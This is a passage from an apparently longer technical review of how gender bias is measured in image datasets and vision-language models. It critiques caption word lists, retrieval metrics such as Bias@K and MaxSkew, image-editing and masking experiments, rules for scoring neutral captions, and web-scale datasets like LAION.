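If men make up half of a collection but make up eight of the ten images returned, the score is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. The score is zero when the returned images have the same proportion of men as the collection.

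To see what these scores measure, Smith and colleagues tested a program that doesn't use the images themselves. After gendered words are removed from the query and the captions, it ranks the images by the words their captions share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They call it "theoretically fair" because it only counts words. The table shows its scores on COCO's validation images, before and after they removed images of men to make the groups equal in size.

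| Program | Bias@5, all labelled images | Bias@5, equal groups | MaxSkew@25, all labelled images | MaxSkew@25, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word counting | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The word counter scores about the same as CLIP on every measure. CLIP's Bias@5 of 0.20 is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about gender, since the word counter can't have learned anything and gets 0.22. The score doesn't rule that out either, because two programs can reach the same average in different ways. On the unequal groups, random choice looks the most biased of the three because about 70 percent of the labelled images show men.

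Equal groups bring Bias@K close to zero because it has a sign, so opposite scores cancel when averaged. The average can be zero however strong the stereotyping is, as long as it is equally strong in both directions. Suppose a query about skateboarding returns eight men and two women, and a query about cooking returns two men and eight women. Their Bias@K scores are 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero. MaxSkew is 0.47 for both queries, so its average is also 0.47.

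MaxSkew has a different weakness, which is that even random selection scores above zero on average. In 25 images drawn at random from equal groups, the more frequent gender makes up 58 percent on average, and ln(0.58 / 0.5) is about 0.15, which accounts for the random program's score. The baseline for CLIP's 0.24 is therefore about 0.15, not zero.

A program that ignores gender can still return many more men for some queries because the share of men varies with what the images show. Smith and colleagues sorted the images into 20 groups by the meaning of their neutralised captions and compared each group's share of men with the average. The share of men was 27.9 percentage points higher for skateboarding and 24.0 points higher for ball games, but 16.2 points lower for kitchens and 30.7 points lower for street scenes with umbrellas and fire hydrants. Tennis, unlike skateboarding and ball games,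 was below the average, by 6.0 points.

These differences come mostly from the photographs, but the labels come from a word list, which may have made the differences look larger or smaller than they are. Surfing, for example, was 10.1 points above the average. If people write "surfer" more readily for men, as the study of sports names suggests, the list missed more men than women in the surfing photographs, and the true figure is higher.

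The word counter is fair in the sense that it doesn't prefer men, but a person who searches for skateboarders still sees mostly men. Smith and colleagues want to measure what a model adds to its data, and the data's own imbalance interferes with that measurement. Someone who cares about what users see would count that imbalance as part of the bias.

The same team's results with a text classifier support the same conclusion. It guessed the gender label from neutralised captions with an AUC of 78.0 percent, while image classifiers reached 71.9 percent on whole pictures and 63.4 percent with black rectangles over the people. Other researchers have trained much better image classifiers on COCO, so this comparison does not show that captions without gendered words reveal more about gender than the pictures do.

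Some of the 78.0 percent may also come from gendered words that the neutralising list left in place, rather than from context. The list has no entry for "guy" or "mom". If one writer calls a person a "man" and another calls him a "guy", the program changes "man" to "person" but leaves "guy", and the classifier can predict the gender from that word. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with a longer list.

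### Editing the person and keeping the background

If men and women appear in different surroundings, one remedy is to edit the images so that both appear in the same ones. Smith and colleagues took COCO images that showed one person and had a label derived from the caption. They cut out the rectangle around the person, gave it to an image editor with instructions such as "Turn this person into a woman", and pasted the result back. This produced a male and a female version of each photograph with the same background.

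Many edits failed, so the team filtered them automatically. For each edited person, they used CLIP to find the 50 most similar people among the real and edited images. They accepted the edit if more than 8 percent of these people came from real images and more than half had the intended gender. Of 11,541 photographs, 3,973 had at least one acceptable edit of each kind.

Five versions of CLIP scored 0.23 to 0.29 on MaxSkew@25 with the original photographs and 0.22 to 0.24 with the edited pairs. Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the measured bias comes from backgrounds rather than the person's gender.

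The scores do not fully support this conclusion. Every background occurs twice in the edited set, once with a man and once with a woman. A model that ranked images only by their backgrounds would place the two versions next to each other, so its top 100 images would contain about 50 of each gender and its MaxSkew@100 would be near zero. The original CLIP scored 0.18 on the edited set, which corresponds to about 60 images of one gender and 40 of the other, and 0.20 on the unedited photographs. Something inside the edited rectangle must still have affected the ranking.

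Editing an image to change a person's gender may change other things too. Smith and colleagues warn that the editor may put women in pink or give men heavy beards. The model may then respond to the clothes or to flaws in the edit. To avoid fixed categories, they tried asking for a more "feminine" or "masculine" person, but the results were often unusable. The filter also tends to keep simple scenes.

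Another problem is that the team tested CLIP on images they had filtered partly with CLIP. When they replaced it in the filter with another image model, DINO, only 571 photographs remained, and CLIP's MaxSkew@25 fell from 0.23 to 0.15, a larger change than the editing had produced.

Making edited pairs does not in principle require a word list, because the editing instruction determines the gender label. An editor could make male and female versions of an unlabelled surfer as easily as of a labelled one. Smith and colleagues started with labelled images to avoid ambiguity, so their pairs leave out the images that the list misses.

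### Hiding the person or the background

Meister and colleagues wanted to know where in an image the information about gender is. They trained several classifiers to predict COCO's caption-derived labels, hiding something different in both the training and test images for each one. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| What the classifier sees | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
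| The person on a black background | 92.6% |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.5% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 76.0% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.7% |
| A white rectangle on black, showing only the person's size and position | 58.3% |

The person alone is nearly as informative as the whole image, so the labels don't depend only on the background, though the background is informative too. Blacking out the person's exact outline leaves the shape of the body visible, which helps explain why the classifier does better on those images than on ones where a black rectangle covers the person.

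A simple statistical model could predict gender without the image, scoring 75.4 percent using only a list of which of COCO's 80 object types were present. Skateboards, ties and snowboards predicted men, while hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears predicted women. Even ten object types picked at random gave 58.0 percent, so removing a few stereotyped objects from a test set will not remove the context cues.

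Removing everything that indicates gender would destroy much of the scene. Meister and colleagues used another team's method to train a program that blanks out the parts of an image that reveal gender. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8 percent belonged to the background and 23.2 percent to people.

A successful classifier proves that a cue exists in the dataset, but a captioning model may not use that cue. Burns and colleagues came closer to testing this when they hid the people in their test images and had captioning models describe the rest. Their best model still used masculine words 1.98 times as often as feminine ones, and the ratio was above 3.45 for the ordinary models. Some of this imbalance may have nothing to do with the scene, since a model trained on three men for every woman may default to "man" when the person's gender is unclear.

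### Context in images that people have labelled

All the experiments so far use labels from captions, so they don't show whether the context cues come from the photographs or from writers who guess gender from context. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) studied four collections whose gender labels come from people who looked at the pictures. One is based on the COCO labels that Dora Zhao and colleagues collected in 2021, excluding images with several people. It has 1,568 images of women and 3,156 of men.

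The cues remained, since a classifier given only the objects present in each image predicted the human-annotated label correctly for 76.3 percent of the COCO images. The numbers of men and women were equal, so guessing would give 50 percent. The classifier's accuracy was 60.9 percent with only the background, 56.3 percent with only coarse colour and 51.0 percent with only brightness. Accuracy with objects was similar on the other three collections, from 70.6 to 81.3 percent.

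The "objects" here include clothing, which the object detector also reports, and the example that Hirota and colleagues print includes a skirt. Part of the 76.3 percent therefore comes from how the person is dressed, not from contextual objects such as an oven or a snowboard. The figure also isn't comparable with Meister and colleagues' 75.4 percent, which is an AUC and uses COCO's own 80 object types.

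Hirota and colleagues then altered the images and measured how bias scores changed. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10 to 30 percent of the objects, or blurred everything except the person. When people checked 200 strongly altered images from each collection, they still chose the original gender label at least 99.5 percent of the time.

They asked models 81 questions, such as whether the person was friendly, could work independently or would be suited to teaching. The bias score is the percentage of "yes" answers for men minus the percentage for women. It can differ from zero even if a model never reacts to gender, because the answers for each gender are an average over contexts:

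P(yes | woman) = Σ P(yes | woman, context) × P(context | woman),

where the sum runs over all contexts. Suppose a model says that 80 percent of people in offices can work independently, but only 40 percent of people in kitchens, whatever their gender. If 60 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men are in kitchens and the rest are in offices, it says "yes" for 56 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men. The gap of 16 percentage points comes entirely from where the photographers found them.

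In the most striking result, weakly blurring the background changed the COCO score of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a chatbot-style model that accepts pictures, by 166 percent. The *Supplementary Material for Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* lists the raw scores, which help show how large this change is. A negative score means more "yes" answers for women.

| Model | Original score (points) | With weak background blur | Change in points | Published percentage change |
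|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| EAGLE-8B | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −3.69 | −3.88 | 0.19 | 6% |

The scores of the last three models changed by nearly the same amount, about a fifth of a percentage point, but the relative changes range from 6% to 39% because a smaller original score gives a larger percentage. Hirota and colleagues excluded scores below half a point for this reason, but a score of 0.57 is just above that limit. The first two models changed more, by 1.6 to 1.9 points. These changes are still small compared with the score's possible range, and the tables give no margins of error for them.

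Blurring the backgrounds nearly tripled the gap for LLaVA-OneVision, whereas it should have narrowed the gap if the backgrounds had caused it. Perhaps the backgrounds had been offsetting a tendency to say "yes" for women, or the model behaves differently when half the picture is out of focus. The experiment shows that the score is sensitive to the background, but not what the score would be without context cues.

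Brightness serves as a comparison because it hardly predicts gender. Changing it had little effect on the scores, which Hirota and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But brightness may have had less effect because the edits changed the pictures less. The strongest change was 30 steps on a scale of 256, which many viewers would barely notice, whereas a blacked-out object is obvious.

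Retrieval scores changed less. For one version of CLIP, weak blurring raised MaxSkew on the COCO images from 0.126 to 0.142. If the two groups are equal in size, the more frequent gender's share of the 1,000 images returned rose from about 57 to 58 percent.

Small shifts can still change a ranking when models have similar scores. On FACET, another of the four collections, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model in the comparison to the second most biased after objects were blacked out. Its original score was 0.65 points, and the next two models scored 0.68 and 0.72, so the original order of these three was hardly worth reporting.

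Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score together with its sensitivity to such changes. They also suggest a combined score,

β = bias × (1 + αΔ),

where Δ is the relative change, written as a fraction, and α sets how much stability counts. Because Δ is the change divided by the original bias, the product of bias and Δ is just the change in points, and β equals the bias plus α times that change. This removes the inflation for models with small scores. The result depends heavily on α, though. In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a 10 percent change is more reliably unbiased than one with 0.03 and a 50 percent change. The formula agrees only if α is above 2.

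*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) hides one named thing at a time to show which objects matter, which blacking out objects at random doesn't do. A vision-language model finds the 50 images that best match a phrase and locates the matching parts of each, usually about 7 percent of the picture. The method covers those parts and compares the tested model's output before and after. Several current captioning models leaned towards men when a picture contained a tie or a toaster, and towards women when it contained a cake or a hair dryer.

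The vision-language model selects the images for this test without using gender labels, so a word list can't distort the selection. But the model may have associations of its own. If it mostly finds ties on men, covering a tie also covers part of a man's clothing.

### Pictures in which gender is not visible

Word lists tend to drop pictures of people whose gender is hard to see, unless the caption writers guess it. A few researchers test models on these pictures. *BioPro* uses the COCO images that annotators marked "unsure" and counts a caption as biased if it states the person's gender. The test still depends on gender labels, but people assign them, and a correct caption uses a neutral word.

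For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used an image generator to make 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, all showing faceless or hidden figures. A person removed any pictures with visible signs of gender. When asked to describe what the person in the picture was doing, three of the four models tested almost never stated a gender. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80 percent of the delivery drivers men.

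The answers changed when the researchers made the models choose "male" or "female". All four labeled every firefighter male, a reasonable guess because about 95 percent of American firefighters are men. But they also labeled 88 to 97 percent of the hairdressers male, when a guess based on who usually does the job would have been "female", since 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

These pictures would probably never enter a test based on a word list, because an accurate caption would use "person" or "hairdresser". A model could have almost no gender gap on the labelled COCO images and still show this preference for "male" on the rest. Generated pictures may still hint at gender, since a figure without a face can have broad shoulders and a single annotator may not notice every cue. The researchers also found that changing the clothes from blue to pink weakened the male association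 inside a model, so clothing colour can be a cue too.

### Separating the word list from the photographs

Replacing a word list with human annotation is worthwhile because better labels correct wrong genders and can restore images that the list left out. But better labels don't change where men and women were photographed, so they should not be expected to remove the effect of context such as kitchens and skateboards. Hirota and colleagues used images labelled without captions and still found strong context cues.

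Meister and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO's caption-derived gender labels, with a rectangle covering each person, and then tested it on OpenImages, where people had labelled the gender. Its AUC was 60.7 percent on OpenImages, compared with 70.7 percent on COCO. Some of what it learned from COCO's backgrounds therefore also applied to other photographs with other labels. The ten-point drop may reflect caption writers' guesses, but it may equally reflect differences between the datasets' pictures.

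A word list can also alter the bias score through the context cues in the photographs it keeps, even if every label it assigns is right. If the list drops more men on surfboards than men in offices, it changes P(context | man) in the formula for the "yes" answers, which is the mix of surroundings among the men who remain. This is the uneven selection described in the previous section. Human annotators can cause it too, since they also leave out people who are too small or too hard to see.

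Measuring the word list's effect would require changing the list and nothing else. Burns and colleagues came closest by changing the caption threshold, which changed which model did best on the same captions. They counted an image as "man" or "woman" only if at least T of its five captions stated that gender, and as neutral otherwise, then checked how often each model's caption fell into the same class. At low thresholds, the best model was one they had trained to use gendered words almost always. At thresholds of three or more, their more cautious model did better.

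That result concerns older models, and the threshold changed which answers counted as correct, not which images stayed in the test. Burns and colleagues also varied the words, but only in training. When they used nine words per gender instead of one, their model's error went from 7.02 to 6.81 percent on the first test set and from 8.10 to 8.9 percent on the balanced one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues use lists of masculine and feminine terms with recent models, but to interpret a model's internal workings rather than to choose images.

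No published experiment seems to vary only the list used to select test images and report how a current model's bias score changes. Such an experiment would need few resources, because COCO already has captions and human-annotated labels for thousands of images. A researcher could run one model on all of them once, then calculate its gender gap separately for the images each list would keep. The model's answer for each image would stay the same, so any difference between the gaps would come from the lists.

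## Word lists used to score the captions that models write

Researchers also use word lists to score the captions that models write. A model captions a photograph that already has a gender label, and a program searches the caption for listed words. The caption counts as right if the program finds only words for the labelled gender, and wrong if it finds a word for the other gender. If the program finds no gendered word, the caption counts as neutral, and the researcher must decide how to score it.

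When a list is used to score captions, a missing word can hide a model's mistake, whereas in sorting photographs it usually leaves out an image. None of the seven lists compared earlier contains "businessman", so a model that uses the word for a woman in a suit gets a neutral score.

### How to count a neutral caption

In 2018, Burns and colleagues chose not to count neutral words as errors, because they wanted a model to write "person" when the gender isn't obvious. They also pointed out that a model could therefore get a low error rate by never using a gendered word.

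The loophole matters most when a model uses neutral words more often for one gender than the other. Suppose a model captions 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and the person's gender is clear in every photograph. It states the wrong gender for two men and two women, and writes "person" for five of the men and 50 of the women. The error gap below is the men's error rate minus the women's, so a negative number means a higher error rate for women.

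| Treatment of neutral captions | Error, men | Error, women | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| Leave out | 2.1% | 4.0% | −1.9 |
| Count as wrong | 7.0% | 52.0% | −45.0 |

Under the first rule the model looks perfectly even-handed, although it states the right gender for 93 men and only 48 women.

Two of the older captioning models that Tang and colleagues tested show the same effect. Att named men's gender correctly 9.5 points more often than women's, and AdapAtt 27.8 points more often, although their error gaps of −20.7 and −23.0 points make them look about equally biased. They differ because Att wrote neutral captions more often for men, and AdapAtt more often for women.

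Burns and colleagues also compared all three outcomes at once. If P holds the shares of right, wrong and neutral captions for women, Q holds the same shares for men, and M is the average of P and Q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M).

The divergence is 0 when both genders have the same mix of outcomes and 1 when the mixes don't overlap. The ordinary model scored 0.121 and the cautious one 0.018. For women, the cautious model got 13 percent of captions wrong instead of 34, and about half of that difference went to correct captions and half to neutral ones. For men, the error rate barely changed, but the share of correct captions fell from 75 to 59 percent. Part of the gain in equality therefore came from describing men less specifically. The divergence doesn't capture this, because it has no direction and counts a difference in neutral captions the same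 as a difference in wrong ones.

### Errors and reveal rates in six models

Xiang and colleagues count a gender-neutral caption as correct. They count a caption with words for both genders as wrong, because each of their photographs shows one person. They report both the error rate and the reveal rate, which is the share of captions that state a gender. Subtracting the error rate from the reveal rate gives the share of captions that state only the correct gender.

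They tested six openly available models on 1,065 COCO photographs of men and 1,065 of women. The table shows the results for five of them when given no example captions to imitate. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | States gender, men | States gender, women | Wrong, men | Wrong, women | Error gap | Gap if neutral counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 89.4% | 93.5% | 0.47% | 0.56% | −0.09 | 4.0 |
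| Idefics3 | 65.0% | 81.6% | 0.09% | 1.78% | −1.69 | 14.9 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 22.9% | 19.2% | 0.00% | 0.09% | −0.09 | −3.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 49.0% | 60.4% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.00 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.6% | 82.7% | 0.28% | 0.09% | 0.19 | 11.4 |

The sixth model, Qwen-VL, had an error gap of −0.94. One photograph changes the gap by 0.09 points, so these gaps rest on very few captions. Idefics3 got 19 women and one man wrong, and Qwen-VL got 11 women and one man wrong. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. For the other four models, the men's and women's counts differ by at most two captions.

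The reveal rates differ far more. Four of the five models in the table state women's gender more often than men's, as COCO's human caption writers do. For Idefics3, this reverses the result. By the published score it favours men, but it names the right gender for 80 percent of the women and 65 percent of the men. If a neutral caption counts as a fraction λ of an error, the gap becomes

(wrong, men − wrong, women) + λ × (neutral, men − neutral, women).

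For Idefics3 this is −1.69 + 16.62λ, which reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.10. If a neutral caption is considered at least a fifth as bad as a wrong one, the model serves women better by this measure.

Phi-3.5-vision has the lowest error rate partly because it seldom states a gender. It did so in about 448 of 2,130 captions and got one wrong. When given eight random example captions, all containing a gendered word, it stated a gender 91 percent of the time, and its error rate rose from 0.05 to 1.13 percent. The extra gendered captions don't fully explain this increase, because the share of errors among captions that state a gender also rose, from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The model may have been naming gender only in the clearest pictures before, or the examples may have led it to guess.

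The gender of the people in the examples also affects the error rates. With eight examples showing only men, Phi-3.5-vision got 2.25 percent of women and 0.38 percent of men wrong. With eight showing only women, it got 0.79 percent of women and 2.93 percent of men wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that in most of the models, errors rose mainly for the gender that the examples left out. The gender gap reported for a model therefore depends partly on the prompt.

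The second set of photographs, Densely Captioned Images, has only 119 per gender, and no model's error gap there exceeds two photographs. Both human descriptions of every photograph state a gender, but InternVL3.5's captions did so for only 18 percent of them, compared with 55 percent on COCO. Idefics3's did so for 32 percent, compared with 73 percent on COCO. An error gap near zero is weak evidence about how a model treats men and women when its captions leave out gender for most of the photographs.

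### Small gaps in captions, large gaps in pronouns

The same models showed much larger gaps on VisoGender, a collection of photographs of people at work in 23 occupations. Xiang and colleagues gave each model a photograph and the start of a phrase, such as "The doctor and", and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. The phrase ends with either an object, such as a stethoscope, or a second person in the photograph, such as a patient.

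| Model | COCO captions | Densely Captioned Images | Pronoun before an object | Pronoun before a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | 0.84 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | 0.84 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.68 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 0.00 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | −0.84 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

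The right-hand columns may show the true bias, which the left-hand ones obscure. The selection of the COCO images gives some support to this reading, because the caption and annotation checks left few hard cases.

But much of MiniCPM's original gap in errors between women and men came from how it continued an unfamiliar phrase. Without examples of the phrase, it chose "his" for 19 of the 69 women in the object version (27.5 percent) and made no errors on men. With two random examples, its error rate fell to 0.6 percent for women and rose to 5.5 percent for men. The photographs were the same, so the model could evidently recognise these women.

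A model that is forced to choose a gender can favor the opposite one from its free descriptions, so the forced answer doesn't show what it would have written in a caption. In the pictures of faceless workers that Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated, LLaVA described 27 percent of the hairdressers as female, 8 percent as male, and the rest in neutral terms. When asked to guess, it called 97 percent of the hairdressers male.

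The scoring does not penalize neutral captions, which further narrows what the COCO result covers. Together with the selection of the images, this removes the cases where bias would be easiest to see.

### Pictures labelled "unsure"

Annotators marked gender as "unsure" in 3,410 COCO images, which a word list either drops or labels with the caption writers' guess. *BioPro* counts any gendered word in a caption of these images as bias. It scores the 10,780 images with a clear gender separately, because a model could otherwise do well by never mentioning gender. On those images, the aim is to keep the share of gendered captions close to the original model's.

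The study also introduces a way to make captions more neutral without retraining the model. It starts from 5,000 pairs of generated images that differ as little as possible except in the person's gender. Subtracting the model's internal representation of one image from that of the other leaves mostly gender information, and a standard decomposition finds the few directions U in which the pairs differ most. The method then removes those directions from a new image's representation h:

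h′ = h − UUᵀh.

It does this only for images where the gender signal in h is weak. Half of the COCO images were used to set the cut-off and the other half to test the method. The table gives the percentage of captions with a gendered word.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unsure | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unsure | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
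| Instruction in the prompt, version 1 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt, version 2 | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| Removing gender directions | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

LIBRA, an earlier method for reducing gender bias, corrects captions after a model has written them. On images where the person's gender is unclear, it nearly doubled the share of gendered captions for LLaVA-1.5 and more than quadrupled it for LLaVA-NeXT. A test that uses only images with clear gender labels could miss this increase or even give LIBRA a better score, since LIBRA also states gender more often when it is visible.

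Telling the model in the prompt not to assign a gender to ambiguous people reduced gendered words on unsure images more than the new method did, but it also removed more of them from clear ones. To weigh the two effects, the study combines them into one number,

√(u² + d²),

where u is the rate on unsure images and d is the change on clear images, both in percentage points. The new method has the best score for both models, falling from 36.2 to 25.7 for LLaVA-1.5 but only from 15.9 to 14.9 for LLaVA-NeXT.

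This formula weights a one-point change equally in both groups, although there are three times as many clear images as unsure ones. In the test half, the method removed gendered words from roughly 225 captions of unsure images and 620 captions of clear ones. Whether that improves the captions overall depends on how much worse it is to write "man" when the image doesn't support it than to write "person" when the gender is clear.

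The rates have two other weaknesses. On clear images, the score measures only whether a caption states a gender, so a model that called every woman a man would score as well as one that was always right. On unsure images, the annotators' label applies to the largest person in the picture. If a smaller figure is plainly a woman and the caption calls her one, that accurate word counts as bias, so 36.2 percent probably overstates how often LLaVA-1.5 guesses a gender.

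### Longer captions

COCO's human captions are around ten words long. Current models often write several sentences, which use more pronouns and mention more clothing and more people in the background. The extra pronouns can help a word list, but the extra length also creates more chances for false matches. The captions below are invented, and each describes a photograph of one woman.

| Caption | Matches on Xiang and colleagues' list | Score |
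|---|---|---|
| "A firefighter adjusts her helmet." | "her" | Right |
| "A businessman waits for a train." | None | Neutral, so a real error counts as correct |
| "A woman reads under a poster of a male singer." | "woman", "male" | Wrong, although the caption is accurate |
| "A woman watches her dog chase his ball." | "woman", "her", "his" | Wrong, although the caption is accurate |
| "It is unclear whether this person is a man or a woman." | "man", "woman" | Wrong, although the caption states no gender |

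The last case is also a problem for *BioPro*'s measure, which would count an explicit refusal to guess gender as bias because it contains two gendered words.

False conflicts become more likely as captions get longer. If each sentence has a 2 percent chance of containing a gendered word that refers to something other than the main person's gender, a six-sentence caption has about an 11 percent chance of a false match. The 2 percent is an illustration, but it is higher than any of the zero-shot error rates on COCO. Xiang and colleagues avoided much of the problem by asking for one sentence, so their results don't show how well the list would work on a paragraph.

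Longer captions do not always contain more gendered words, and the choice of model can matter more than caption length. On Densely Captioned Images, Qwen-VL wrote about ten words per caption and stated a gender in 87 percent of captions, while Qwen3-VL wrote 32 words per caption and stated a gender in 48 percent.

Longer captions may also be more biased in themselves. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, compared standard captions with ones that language models had enriched with detail. The enriched captions showed more gender bias and more hallucination, meaning mentions of things that aren't in the picture. Models trained on them amplified gender bias by 30.9 percent on average and hallucination by 59.5 percent. A word-list score can mix up the two problems. If a model describes a woman correctly but also mentions a male bystander who isn't there,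 the score counts a gender error.

### Scoring without a finished caption, and checking the scores

Tokas and colleagues add up the probabilities that a captioning model gives to 14 masculine words and to 14 feminine words, whether or not the model writes any of them. For example, a model might write "person" while giving "man" a probability of 0.3 and "woman" 0.05. Ordinary scoring would count this caption as neutral, but the sums show that the model leans male. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and still depends on which words are on the list.

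Published figures on how often a word list and a human reader agree about a model's caption are hard to find. Tang and colleagues measured 92 and 95 percent, but for gender labels taken from human captions. Xiang and colleagues score captions by keyword alone. They use a language model as a judge only for question answering, where it compares each answer with the correct one. A judge that reads the whole caption could tell whether a gendered word refers to a woman or to the poster behind her, but its judgments would need checking against human readers.

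In the COCO test without examples, only 52 captions across all six models were scored as wrong. One person could read them in an hour and find the false conflicts. Finding the mistakes that a word list misses takes longer, because they are among the captions scored as right or neutral, and Phi-3.5-vision alone wrote about 1,680 neutral ones.

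## Web-scale captions and labels made by classifiers

COCO's makers paid five people to describe each photograph. The datasets used to train models such as CLIP are thousands of times larger, and their captions come from web pages. For one of them, LAION-400M, a program searched a public web archive for images with alt text, which a page supplies in case a browser can't display the image. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), the program dropped texts shorter than five characters. It then used CLIP to score how well each remaining text matched its image and dropped low-scoring pairs, which left 413 million.

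People who write alt text often know who is in the picture, so they use a name. The survey *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) gives a typical example, "Musician Justin Timberlake performs at the 2017 Pilgrimage Music & Cultural Festival". Most readers can tell the gender from the name, but none of the seven word lists compared earlier matches any word in the caption. Product titles cause false matches. A program that strips the possessive from "men's waterproof jacket" (an invented title) finds "men", even if the picture shows only a jacket.

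A LAION image has only one caption, so a researcher can't require that two captions state a gender. The conflict rule still catches a caption such as "a man and a woman", but it can't catch disagreement between caption writers. If Bhargava's photograph of a child in school uniform had only one of its captions, the five longer lists would have labelled the child female, male or not at all, depending on the caption. Xiang and colleagues could compare descriptions in Densely Captioned Images only because that dataset has two per picture.

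### Pronouns next to job titles

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-400M for a possible source of the occupational stereotypes they had found in CLIP models. For each of seven job titles, they collected captions containing the title and at least one gendered pronoun, about 65,000 in all. They counted how often each job appeared with each gender. The female share ranged from 25.8 percent for "ceo" to 72.1 percent for "maid".

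The pronoun may refer to someone else, as in "a nurse takes his blood pressure". Such counts can be compared with the pictures using another study. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, took 500 images per occupation from LAION-5B, a larger dataset of the same kind, and used CLIP to classify the gender of the face in each. Four occupations appear in both studies.

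| Occupation | Captions with a pronoun | Female, by pronoun | Female, by picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 18,742 | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Housekeeper | 787 | 65.7% | 91.4% |
| Assistant | 12,423 | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| CEO | 11,939 | 25.8% | 15.0% |

Nurses, housekeepers and CEOs appear much closer to an even gender split in the pronoun counts than in the pictures. If pronouns that refer to someone other than the nurse were male and female equally often, they would have to make up about half of all pronouns in the nurse captions to explain the gap, which seems too many. Writers may also state gender more often when it is unexpected. The datasets differ too, and Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single, clearly classifiable face. The pronoun search gets the direction of each stereotype right but probably understates its size.

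### Captions that state gender and prompts that don't

Seshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, exaggerates the stereotypes in its training data. They gave it prompts such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" for 62 occupations and compared the results with training images whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

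|G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women appeared in 17.6 percent of the training images of mechanics but 1.6 percent of the generated ones, an amplification of 16 percentage points. The average amplification across all prompts and occupations was 12.57 points, excluding occupations that leaned male in one set of images and female in the other.

The prompts never stated a gender, but 59.5 percent of the training captions did. To find these captions, the team searched for nine gendered nouns and adjectives, for pronouns and for people's names, which a program looked up in a list of over 40,000 first names. The lookup can find a gender in "Leana Wen, Planned Parenthood president", which a word list would miss. It can't find one in "BCCI president N Srinivasan", which gives only an initial, and the team expects it to do worse on non-Western names in general.

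Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones. Across occupations, captions tended to state that someone was female less often when the share of women in the pictures was larger (a correlation of −0.46). This is evidence for van Miltenburg's observation that people mention a person's sex when the role is untraditional for it.

By the formula for uneven selection, the odds that a mechanic found by a word list is a man rather than a woman are 0.30 / 0.68, or 44 percent, of the true odds. A researcher who counted only mechanics with a stated gender would find about 33 percent women, nearly twice the share in the pictures.

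The same habit inflated the amplification score, because it compared generated images with training images that included many women whose captions mentioned their gender. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions used | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
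| Only those that state no gender | 8.66 points |
| Those closest to the prompt in wording | 6.76 points |
| Those closest in wording that state no gender | 4.35 points |

Leaving out captions that state a gender removed about a third of the measured amplification. Differences in wording between captions and prompts accounted for more of it, since captions mention clothes, places and activities that the prompts lack. When the team used the training captions as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions that state no gender.

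These results suggest that the model mostly reproduces what it learned for each kind of text. The original gap still matters, because someone who types "mechanic" without a gender gets a far smaller share of women than the training pictures contain.

### Crowd workers and web images

Researchers can avoid the wording problem by having people look at the pictures. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) did this in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* for part of Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with alt text. The makers of Conceptual Captions had replaced names with general terms, so "Harrison Ford" became "actor". Xiang and colleagues' list counts "actor" as masculine, which is right for Ford but would be wrong for any woman whose name was replaced with the same word.

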